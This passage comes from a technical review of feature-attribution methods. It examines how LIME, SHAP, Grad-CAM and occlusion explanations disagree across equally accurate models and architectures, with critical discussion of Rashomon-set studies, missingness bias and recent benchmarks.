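- **Text:** For an LSTM that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.
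- **Images:** LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on the importance of image regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues reported a rank correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP explanations of one neural network that detects intrusions. If the two explanations had come from different networks, an analyst could easily have concluded that the networks used opposite evidence.

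Methods can disagree in this way without either being wrong. With the settings Patel used, a LIME coefficient is the local slope of the score for a feature. A marginal Shapley value in a linear model also depends on how far the feature is from its average. For an applicant with exactly average income, LIME can therefore give income the largest coefficient while SHAP gives it zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and way of altering inputs.

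Using the same method for both models rules out disagreement caused by using different methods, but the conclusion may still depend on which method is chosen. Krishna and colleagues found that on tabular data, methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. If LIME and SHAP agree about the regression but not about the network, the difference found between the two models will depend on the method. An analyst can repeat the comparison with a second method and check whether the same differences appear.

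People tend not to resolve such conflicts systematically. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations that disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and picked gradient times input, a gradient method, in 7% of those that involved it. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date, whether the explanation matched their intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when comparing models, because it favours whichever explanation makes a model look sensible.

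Explanations can also agree without being accurate. Xie and Al-Moubayed studied attributions for features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. On their neural-network classifier, SHAP and two gradient methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. But the attributions poorly predicted how the language model was affected when the researchers changed the features directly. According to a catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, different architectures may learn different but valid reasons for the same prediction, so it isn't clear that their explanations should match.

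### Investigating and reporting a difference

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes four steps for investigating a disagreement between two methods, and they suit a comparison of two models equally well:

1. Check that both explanations cover the same score and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference data.
3. Estimate the sampling error of each by running it with many more queries.
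4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for it.

It also proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, as a suggestion rather than an established standard:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | (1) the model and score; (2) the features and any rescaling for display; (3) the reference data |
| The method | (4) the value function or way of altering inputs; (5) the path or sampling design; (6) the axioms the method satisfies; (7) the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty |
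| The evidence | (8) a check that the explanation changes when the model's parameters or training labels are randomized; (9) a measure of accuracy or stability; (10) known weaknesses in this setting |

The second item is easy to overlook when comparing heatmaps. If the software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, the brightest region looks equally strong in both heatmaps, even if covering it lowers one model's score by 0.6 and the other's by 0.06.

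The checklist is for studies of a single explanation, so two explanations can both satisfy it and still not be comparable. A report on two models should also state which items were the same for both and give the noise floor for each. Publishing both models' predictions for every altered input would let readers recalculate the attributions on another scale or look for differences that the attributions don't show.

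## Do equally accurate models on tabular data give the same explanations?

Models with similar accuracy often get different explanations for the same prediction. The size of the differences is uncertain because the largest study used one explanation method for trees and another for linear models, and in a later study, most kinds of model weren't accurate enough to be compared.

### The Rashomon set

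In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for a common situation in machine learning, in which many models predict about equally well but use the features differently. The Rashomon set is the collection of all such models:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }

F is the class of models being considered, such as all small decision trees. The reference model f_ref is often the most accurate one available, and ε is the additional error the analyst will tolerate. If f_ref has an error rate of 10% and ε is 2 percentage points, the set contains every model in F with an error rate of up to 12%.

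The four small models in the previous section (x₁, x₂, their product and their average) made the same predictions on all the data, so they belong to the same Rashomon set for any ε. But among them they produced three different sets of marginal Shapley values.

For most classes of model, nobody can list every model that is accurate enough, so researchers train many models and keep those that qualify. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rashomon in the Streets* for models that predict a car's actions from 2,131 traffic scenes. They kept models that reached at least 95% of the performance of the best model of the same type. All 100 boosted-tree models qualified, but only 32 of the 116 graph neural networks did. They found significant disagreement between the explanations. Because they compared each type with its own best model, a network and a tree model that both qualified were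 not necessarily equally accurate.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, puts two models in the same Rashomon set if they perform similarly on every measure the developer has chosen, which can include more than error. If fairness is one of those measures, two lending models with equal accuracy would belong to different sets if one was much less fair.

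### A study of 24 datasets

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, from March 2026, compared the explanations of five models trained on each of 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds. The models were three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression. On average, all five gave the same class label for 68.3% of the test cases. For those cases, the study calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP values, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

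The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Across all pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. At least one of the three most important features differed in 76.8% of pairs, although only 8.0% had no top-three feature in common.

A smaller experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

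| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The study concludes that the kind of model determines the explanation, but this fits the linear and tree models better than the neural networks. Explanations from two neural networks differed almost as much as explanations from a neural network and a tree or linear model. The study reports that its theory doesn't account for this, and suggests that training can lead similar networks to different solutions.

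### How much of the gap comes from the models?

The logistic regression was less accurate than the tree models. It averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for XGBoost, so it made about 20% more errors. The study places all five models in the Rashomon set, but a tolerance of 15% above the best error rate would exclude the logistic regression on these averages.

The models also agreed only on labels. Two models can give the same label to every possible input while their scores behave differently. Suppose two lending models approve only applicants who have both a job and savings, and a quarter of applicants fall into each of the four combinations. The first model returns 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The second has log-odds of −3 + 2 × job + 2 × savings and approves anyone above zero. For an applicant with a job but no savings, the marginal Shapley values are:

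| Model | Score scale | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 or 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Second | Log-odds | 1 | −1 |
| Second | Probability | 0.14 | −0.20 |

In the first model, lack of savings counts three times as much as the job. In the second, the two count equally when measured in log-odds, but lack of savings counts 1.4 times as much when measured in probability. The explanations differ because the models' scores differ.

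Another problem is that the study used TreeSHAP to explain the tree models and KernelSHAP to explain the logistic regression, and it does not specify which version of TreeSHAP. If it was the path-dependent version, the two methods used different value functions, which would cause some of the gap between the tree and linear models.

The study doesn't state its score scales either. By default, TreeSHAP software explains XGBoost in log-odds and a standard random forest in probability, while KernelSHAP explains whichever output the analyst supplies. A mismatch in scales could also help explain why the random forest agreed less with the boosted trees (0.59 to 0.61) than the boosted trees did with each other (0.71 to 0.73). The study attributes this gap to differences in how the two kinds of ensemble combine their trees.

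The LIME results are easier to interpret because LIME treats every model the same way and normally explains class probabilities. On five datasets, the mean correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree models and logistic regression. This gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the 0.261 gap found with SHAP. The study attributes the smaller gap to LIME approximating every model with a linear one, which makes different models look more alike. The mixture of SHAP methods could also have widened the SHAP gap. The two results come from different collections of datasets, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

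### A control that probably compared a model with itself

A second experiment, designed to rule out randomness in training, used 20 datasets and the same training and test cases for every model. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of the pairs were below 0.5. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 every time. The study reports this as its central result and concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap.

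But the seed probably had no effect. The study's main experiment used XGBoost's default settings, under which each tree is built from all the rows and columns, so the seed has nothing to randomize. Both runs would then produce the same model, which would explain the perfect correlation on every dataset.

The control rules out different training cases as the reason for the low agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression, but it doesn't measure how much explanations vary between training runs with some randomness. That variation can be large. In most of the 77 public datasets described earlier, the top-ranked feature changed with the seed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found a similar effect in neural networks for images. Even when the networks predicted the same class, changing the initial weights led to less overlap between explanations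 than changing the order of the training data did.

### The theorem and the COMPAS example

The study also presents a theorem for data in which features interact. A feature's Shapley value can depend on the other features in a tree model but not in a linear one. According to the theorem, the resulting gap between explanations doesn't disappear with more data, because a linear model can't learn interactions.

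For the same reason, the linear model will usually have different scores and lower accuracy than the tree when interactions are strong. The theorem therefore predicts the largest gaps where the two models are least likely to be equally accurate. It is also wrong that the gap is zero whenever no features interact. If accident risk is high for both the youngest and the oldest drivers, a tree can fit this curve but a linear model can't, even without interactions.

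The study's data fit the theorem only loosely. Substantial disagreement occurred in 12.3% of pairs on a banknote dataset with four features and in 61.4% on a text dataset with 856. The study's explanation for this is interactions, but noise in the ranking of the many unimportant words could also lower the correlation.

An example about reoffending illustrates how much these figures need checking. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and researchers often train their own models on its public data. The study lists the following weights for one defendant whom all five models considered high-risk:

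| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | Not listed |
| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Race | Not listed | 0.05 |

The study reports a rank correlation of 0.30. However, each column already adds up to 1, so the missing weights should be zero, which gives a correlation of 0.66 over the six features. Over the four features that appear in both lists, it is 0.60. Both values are too high to count as substantial disagreement under the study's threshold. But the top feature differs, and a defendant would probably care more about that than the correlation.

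Two findings hold despite these objections. Models that give a case the same label can rank its features quite differently, and tree models agreed with one another more than with linear models under both SHAP and LIME. Some individual differences are also large. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for reliance on sex would have found it only in the explanation of the logistic regression. The average size of the gap is still uncertain, as is whether model type is its only cause.

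### A stricter test of accuracy

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb reported much less disagreement. They trained 85 models from six families, including linear models, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The models predicted California house values from 8 features and red wine quality from 11. Only models with a squared error within 15% of the best one qualified.

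| | California houses | Red wines |
|---|---|---|
| Models that qualified | 16 boosted | 16 forest-type, 11 boosted |
| Comparisons with different top features, SHAP | 10% | 12% |
| Comparisons with different top features, LIME | 3% | Under 1% |

No linear model or neural network qualified on either dataset. The study therefore can't show whether their explanations would have differed, and its low rates of disagreement apply only to tree ensembles. It does suggest that when a tree ensemble is compared with a linear model, the two often aren't equally accurate.

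A shared top feature is also a weaker form of agreement than a high rank correlation. If two rankings of eight features share the top feature and order the other seven at random, their rank correlation is only 1/3 on average. Two models could therefore agree on the top feature and still disagree substantially by the March study's standard.

Spieker and colleagues suspected that many of the differences came from the explanation method, and tested this. Suppose location ranks first for one model and income for another. If the explanations reflect a real difference between the models, changing location by a fixed amount should affect the first model's prediction more than the second's, and changing income should do the reverse. Under SHAP, the test failed in 76% of the disagreements on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. Under LIME, it failed in 72% on the housing data, and the wine data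 had too few disagreements to test. If each half of the test were a coin toss, the test would fail about 75% of the time.

Spieker and colleagues concluded that differences between explanations of equally good models are often artefacts of the explanation method. Their test only partly supports this. A feature can have a large Shapley value simply because its value is unusual, even if changing it slightly has little effect, so the failures could mean that SHAP and the test measured different things. The researchers also checked only 50 cases per dataset and acknowledge that shifting one feature can create unrealistic inputs.

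LIME's explanations may agree almost perfectly across the models because one feature dominates in all of them, or because LIME's linear fits hide differences between them. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should be the same when models use the same internal mechanism and should otherwise show how the models differ, since models that agree on one region of inputs may diverge elsewhere. High agreement is therefore not enough to recommend an explanation method.

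### Model class reliance

An analyst who has several good models can report how much their explanations vary instead of choosing one. Fisher and colleagues proposed model class reliance, which is the range of a feature's permutation importance over the Rashomon set:

MCR(ε) = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], over all f in R(ε)

Model reliance, MR(f), is the model's error after shuffling a feature divided by its original error. If the highest MR(f) among good models is close to 1, none of them relies much on the feature. If the lowest is well above 1, they all rely on it.

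For example, suppose a dataset records the floor area of each flat twice, in square metres and in square feet. After rescaling, the two columns are identical, with a variance of 1. The price equals the area plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Consider all models of the form

f(x) = a × metres + (1 − a) × feet, with a between 0 and 1

These models make the same predictions on the data, and each has an average squared error of 0.5. Shuffling the metres column raises the error to 0.5 + 2a².

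| a | Error after shuffling metres | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 |

The metres and feet columns each have a model class reliance of [1, 5], so some good models do not use a given column, while others depend on it heavily. If the analyst shuffles both columns together, the error rises to 2.5 in every model and the range becomes [5, 5]. Every good model relies on the floor area, but either column can supply it, which an explanation of a single model would not show.

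Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS. They couldn't query the tool, but they had its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They studied a flexible class of models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, and accepted those whose error was up to about 10% above a reference model's.

| Features shuffled together | Model class reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
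| Race and sex | [1.00, 1.56] | [1.00, 1.73] |
| Age, prior offences and type of charge | [1.77, 3.61] | [1.62, 3.96] |

For any good model in the class, shuffling race and sex raises the error by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. Drawing a conclusion about COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through features missing from the data. Prior offences may also partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups.

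The choice of model class matters too. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues used a class of linear models to study a curved relationship. Their 95% intervals were reliable when the curvature was moderate but not when it was strong. The intervals were also two to four times as wide as those from a standard method that refits a single model to resampled data.

The class can include several kinds of model, so an analyst could calculate one range for forests and another for networks, then see whether they overlap. Fisher and colleagues showed how to calculate conservative bounds on the range for linear and kernel models but considered neural networks an open problem. An analyst can train many networks and report the range among the good ones, which will usually be narrower than the full range.

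### The Rashomon importance distribution

A different sample of the same population can produce a very different Rashomon set. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* by making 500 bootstrap resamples of a 124-case dataset, each drawn at random from the original cases with repeats allowed. The number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. Feature importance was measured as a difference in error, so zero means that a model doesn't need the feature. For one feature, importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that good models can do without the feature in the first resample but not in the second.

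Their remedy is to combine the resamples into a distribution:

RID(k) = average over resamples of (good models with importance ≤ k) / (all good models)

Suppose the first of two resamples has 4 good models, 1 of which doesn't rely on the feature, and the second has 100, 50 of which don't. RID(0) is the average of 25% and 50%, or 37.5%, because each resample counts equally however many good models it has. The analyst can then report a 62.5% probability that the feature's importance is above zero, or give the middle half of the distribution.

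Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes related to HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. The most consistently important gene was LINC00486, which had not been linked to HIV in the literature. Its importance had a 78.4% probability of being above zero. Model class reliance would have been inconclusive, because its range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. A single good model that does not use the gene brings the bottom of the range down to zero, even if most good models use it.

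In simulations with known answers, the method's intervals, computed from one training dataset, contained the correct importance on new datasets 95% of the time. But the method requires a complete Rashomon set for each resample, and when the paper appeared, researchers could compute these only for sparse decision trees, linear models and generalized linear models. It therefore can't yet replace a comparison between a forest and a neural network. The probabilities also depend on how the method counts models, since it counts each tree separately even when many are nearly identical.

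### Statements that all good models support

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, proposed reporting only what all good models agree on. For each case, their method keeps a feature if its attribution has the same sign in every good model. It then ranks one feature above another only if the first has a larger attribution in all of those models. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked.

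For the two loan models in the previous section, the method would report that income and debt had larger attributions than savings and years in the job, because this was true in both models. It would leave the order of income and debt undecided, because income ranked higher in one model and debt ranked higher in the other. It would omit age, which counted for the applicant in one model and against the applicant in the other.

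Averaging would have hidden these disagreements. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, had the same effect on the outcome. All five networks were accurate, but for a case where the two features had equal values, four of them gave x₂ the larger attribution. The average model's attributions were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, which wrongly made x₂ look more important. The consensus method correctly left the two unranked and placed both above x₃. It also dropped a fourth feature, which had no effect on the outcome, because its attribution was positive in some networks and negative in others.

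They then applied the method to 1,446 house prices, using models that add up a separate effect for each feature. They accepted models with up to 200 dollars more error than the best. For the cheapest house, which sold for about 52,000 dollars, the accepted models' predictions ranged from 40,000 to 83,000. In all of them, the poor overall quality and small first floor had the largest effects. In the best-fitting model, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price, but the method left this effect out because other accepted models gave it the opposite sign.

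Increasing the tolerance makes the remaining statements safer but reduces their number. Correlated features can reduce the number further because different models may rely on different features in a correlated group. Laberge and colleagues removed strongly correlated features from the housing data for this reason.

The method compares features within each model before it compares the models, so doubling all of one model's attributions makes no difference. But it doesn't fix every mismatch of scale, such as one between log-odds and probability. Laberge and colleagues worked out exact calculations for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For other types of model, an analyst can check which statements hold for all the models they have trained, though those statements might not hold for models they haven't trained.

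### A reliability score for each case

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a simpler summary. For k models that give a case the same label, its reliability score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ over i < j of ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x))

Here φᵢ(x) is the list of attributions from model i, and ρ is the Spearman correlation. The study suggests treating an explanation as stable if the score is above 0.7 and as unreliable if it is below 0.5. In a test that calculated the score from four models, the fifth agreed with them in 89.2% of the high-scoring cases and 34.1% of the low-scoring ones. The thresholds came from the same data as the test, so they may work less well on other data. The study describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

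The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. With four tree models and one linear model, six of the ten pairs contain only tree models. If those six pairs each have a correlation of 0.9 and the other four each have 0.45, the score is 0.72. The explanation would count as stable even though every tree model disagreed substantially with the linear model. Adding more boosted tree models would raise the score further. An analyst comparing kinds of model should therefore report the average correlation within each kind separately from the average between kinds.

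Unlike a low score, a partial order shows which features the models disagree about. The score still helps find cases that need a closer look. It requires no further training if the analyst already has several candidate models, though explaining five models takes about five times as many predictions as explaining one.

### Does advice based on one model hold for another?

Equally accurate models can give different explanations of what a refused loan applicant would need to change to be approved. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who would need to earn £5,000 more under one model and £15,000 more under another that is equally accurate. If the applicant earned only £5,000 more, they would still be refused under the second model.

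Ganesh and colleagues cite four studies showing that counterfactuals from one model in a Rashomon set often fail for others. They point out that this matters most when a lender regularly updates its models, because advice from the old model may be invalid by the time the applicant reapplies.

A counterfactual from one model may fail on a second model even if the second model's counterfactual works on the first. In the example, if earning more never hurts an application, a rise of £15,000 would lead to approval under both models, while a rise of £5,000 would lead to approval under only one. Testing a counterfactual on all the other good models takes only one prediction per model. The lender could then recommend a change that leads to approval under all of them, but here the applicant would need an income rise three times as large as the first model requires.

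## Do explanations carry over between architectures for images and text?

Explanations carry over only partly from one image network or language model to another, and few studies have measured this directly. For images, explanations differ partly because networks react differently to covered regions, and those reactions are weak evidence of what the networks use in an ordinary photograph.

### Black patches that look like crosswords

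To find out whether a network uses a dog's face, an analyst has to cover the face with something. The network then responds to the cover as well as to the loss of the face, and the part of the response that comes from the cover is called missingness bias.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this bias in two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S is a vision transformer with 22 million. The researchers trained both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from 10,000 other photographs. They painted the patches black for the ResNet and deleted them from the sequence the transformer processes.

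When patches were missing from a picture of a flatworm, the ResNet classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while the transformer classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug". The pattern held across the test images. When half of each image was missing, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first, and they were largely unrelated to the original label once a quarter of the image was gone. The transformer's predictions took longer to change, and they usually changed to a related class.

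Filling the patches with an average colour, a random colour or random noise caused similar trouble for the ResNet. Blurring them caused less, but a blurred patch still shows roughly what was there. In another test, the researchers removed people from photographs, and the labels for the other objects changed more often for a ResNet than for a transformer.

Missingness bias can make two networks look different even when they use the same evidence. Suppose both recognize a dog only by its face, and covering the face with a black square lowers each network's score by 0.3. The second network's score also falls by 0.4 whenever a black square appears against a bright sky. An occlusion map would rank the sky above the face for the second network but not for the first. The networks respond differently to the same altered image, but neither uses the sky in the original image.

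### One network, eight colours

LIME also covers patches, so Jain and colleagues tested how much its explanations depend on the colour of the cover. They used eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the lists of most important patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of ten patches that share five have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

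For the same ResNet and photograph, covering patches with different colours produced explanations that agreed barely more than random ones. An analyst who used black for one network and grey for another could therefore get two unrelated explanations because of the colour alone. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because deleting a patch leaves nothing to colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

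An analyst comparing two networks can apply this test by repeating each explanation with several colours, to measure how much colour alone changes it. If switching from black to white changes the ResNet's explanation as much as switching from the ResNet to the transformer does, the comparison has not shown a difference between the networks.

### Swapping explanations between networks

In a further test, Jain and colleagues checked whether an explanation of one network works for another. They removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the network changed its answer. A good explanation should change the answer after only a few removals. They tried four explanations on each network:

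- its own LIME explanation
- one from a network with the same architecture but a different random seed
- one from the other architecture
- a random ranking of the patches

On the ResNet, all four explanations changed the answer at about the same rate. Black patches disrupted the model so much that the choice of patches hardly mattered. On the transformer, its own explanation had the most effect, followed by the one from the other seed. The ResNet's explanation and the random one had little effect.

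This result may not show that the two architectures use different parts of an image, because the ResNet's explanations depended on black patches and so may have been poor explanations even of the ResNet. The researchers repeated the test with networks that had seen images with half their patches missing during training. On the retrained ResNet, the network's own explanation now worked better than the transformer's or another ResNet's. The comparison with the transformer is better evidence of a difference between the architectures, although the comparison with the other ResNet shows that two networks of the same architecture can also differ.

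Retraining has its own cost. The retrained network is a different model, and an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

### Deleting patches is not a black-box method

A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Jain and colleagues removed tokens after this step, before the layers that combine information from different patches. This changes the forward pass, the calculation that leads from input to prediction, so an analyst needs the network's code and weights and can't do it just by sending images to the model. The method also doesn't work on an ordinary ResNet, because its filters slide over a complete grid of pixels.

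Comparing a ResNet given blacked-out patches with a transformer given deleted ones therefore involves two ways of removing a feature. The fairer black-box comparison gives both networks the same blacked-out images. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues report that black patches also disturbed the transformer much less than the ResNet, though more than deleting patches did. The networks therefore react differently to identical images, but their training schedules also differed, which leaves some doubt about how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

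### Correcting the outputs instead

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, proposed a correction that leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the model's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, and applies

R(z) = Wz + b

where z is the list of logits, W is a table of weights and b is a list of shifts. To choose W and b, the analyst collects predictions for many inputs and for altered copies of them. The fit then brings the corrected prediction for each altered copy as close as possible to the class the model chose for the original. This problem has no false optima, so a standard search reaches the best possible correction of this form.

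Suppose a model's logit for "tumour" exceeds its logit for "healthy" by 2 on a brain scan. Black patches over irrelevant parts of the scan reduce the difference by 3, to −1, which changes the model's answer to "healthy". If black patches have the same effect on most scans, adding 3 to the "tumour" logit restores the original answer.

Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class with and without the alterations:

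bias = Σ p′(c) · ln[ p′(c) / p(c) ]

Here p(c) is the share of original inputs that the model puts in class c, and p′(c) is the share of altered inputs. If a model classifies half of the original scans as healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias is zero if the shares don't change.

The tests covered eight medical datasets, with a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions, and XGBoost for tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although it adjusts only the model's outputs. Retraining left a bias of 0.17 on one set of exam questions, but did best on brain scans, where it reduced the bias to 0.0007. MCal's results depended on fitting a separate correction for each share of missing features, and a single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining. The corrected models were at least as accurate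 as the originals, and in a test of training time, each fit took five seconds or less.

XGBoost has a built-in way to handle empty cells, but on two of the three tables, using it produced more bias than filling the cells with column averages. The advantage of deleting tokens in a vision transformer may therefore not extend to other architectures.

Whether MCal improves explanations is less certain. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after the correction. But the correction is fitted to keep the model's original answer when patches are missing, so this score could improve even if the ranking of the patches did not. The fit also counts "tumour" as the right answer when the missing patches cover the whole tumour, so it can hide some of the real effect of losing evidence.

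MCal needs scores for every class, but no access to the model's internals. With four classes, the correction has 20 parameters to fit. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it has 1,001,000, so the analyst would need far more data or a simpler correction. An analyst comparing two architectures would have to fit a separate correction for each and then explain the corrected models. Sridhar and colleagues did not test whether this makes explanations of different architectures more alike.

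### Six networks that judge authenticity

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, April 2026) measured agreement between explanations directly. Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know what makes an AI-generated image look authentic to people. They had ratings from 25 people for 1,367 images and trained networks to predict each image's average rating.

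They used six pretrained networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which is a smaller ResNet trained without labels. They kept each network fixed and trained a small additional network on top to produce the rating. They repeated this ten times per architecture, with different random seeds and data splits. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion that blacks out squares of three sizes around every pixel.

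The table shows the correlations between heatmaps for the same image. The first column of results compares the ten variants of one architecture, and the second compares different architectures.

| Method | Within an architecture | Across architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | Low to moderate |
| LIME | 0.76 to 0.88 | Low |
| Pixel masking | Not measured | Near zero, except 0.35 between the two VGG networks |

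For Grad-CAM and LIME, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten heatmaps of each architecture before comparing architectures. Averaging removes noise and should raise agreement, so noise between training runs is unlikely to explain the low values. For pixel masking, they used only one variant per architecture because a single image took about two hours across all 60 variants.

The high values within an architecture are weaker evidence of consistent explanations than they seem, because all ten variants shared the same fixed network and differed only in the small part on top of it. Training the whole network ten times would probably have produced more varied explanations.

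The networks also differed in what they predicted. Authentic-looking images tend to have high technical quality, and the two VGG networks mainly predicted quality. After the researchers removed the effect of quality ratings, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. A difference between a VGG network's heatmap and another network's could therefore correctly reflect a difference in what the two networks respond to.

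Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 were closest in accuracy, with predictions that correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3 were clearly less accurate. According to Re Depaolini and Hasson, explanations agreed only weakly even among networks with similar accuracy, although agreement varied a lot from image to image. For some images, pixel-masking maps from different networks had correlations above 0.5.

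Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. LIME's linear model accounted for only 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions, so its heatmaps left out much of their behaviour. Pixel masking used black squares, which could have introduced missingness bias, and the study did not test other colours. All six networks are convolutional, so the results show that explanations can differ between convolutional designs but include no comparison with a transformer.

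Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants gave a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, higher than that of any single architecture. The researchers could explain this combined model with pixel masking, which needs only predictions. That produces one heatmap instead of six, but it doesn't show which of the six networks, if any, uses the same cues as people.

### Does the best method stay the best?

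Nishankar and colleagues, who timed explanation methods on eight image classifiers, also scored 13 methods on those classifiers. Unlike the authenticity study, their August 2026 benchmark tests whether a method that works well on one network also works well on another, and it covers more architectures.

One score was the Pointing Game, the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. A random point would land in the box 61% of the time. The table gives results for Grad-CAM and the three black-box methods on four of the networks. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other three are transformers of different designs.

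| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM was the best of these four methods on three networks and worse than a random point on the fourth, EfficientViT. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information more evenly over the image, and Grad-CAM's highest point often fell in the background. The black-box methods don't use the network's internal features, and their scores varied less, but their ranking also changed between networks. Across all eight networks, LIME scored highest of the three on five and occlusion on the other three.

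Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between the rankings for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

The correlation of 0.35 compares rankings of explanation methods, so it doesn't measure how well two networks' explanations agree. Suppose LIME's heatmap peaks on a dog's ear for one network and on its paw for another. Both peaks are inside the box around the dog, so LIME gets the same score on both networks even though the heatmaps differ. If every method gave the same heatmaps for both networks, the rankings would be identical, so a low correlation does mean that some heatmaps differ. It doesn't show which ones, or by how much. Many methods also had nearly equal scores, so small differences could reorder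 them.

The score is also based on the assumption that a good explanation highlights the object. If a network recognizes a boat by the water around it, a correct heatmap would score lower. Nishankar and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on the object's position, based on how the network's score changes when pixels are altered, but it could not distinguish between the methods. Each explanation was for the class the network predicted, so when two networks disagreed about an image, their explanations were for different classes.

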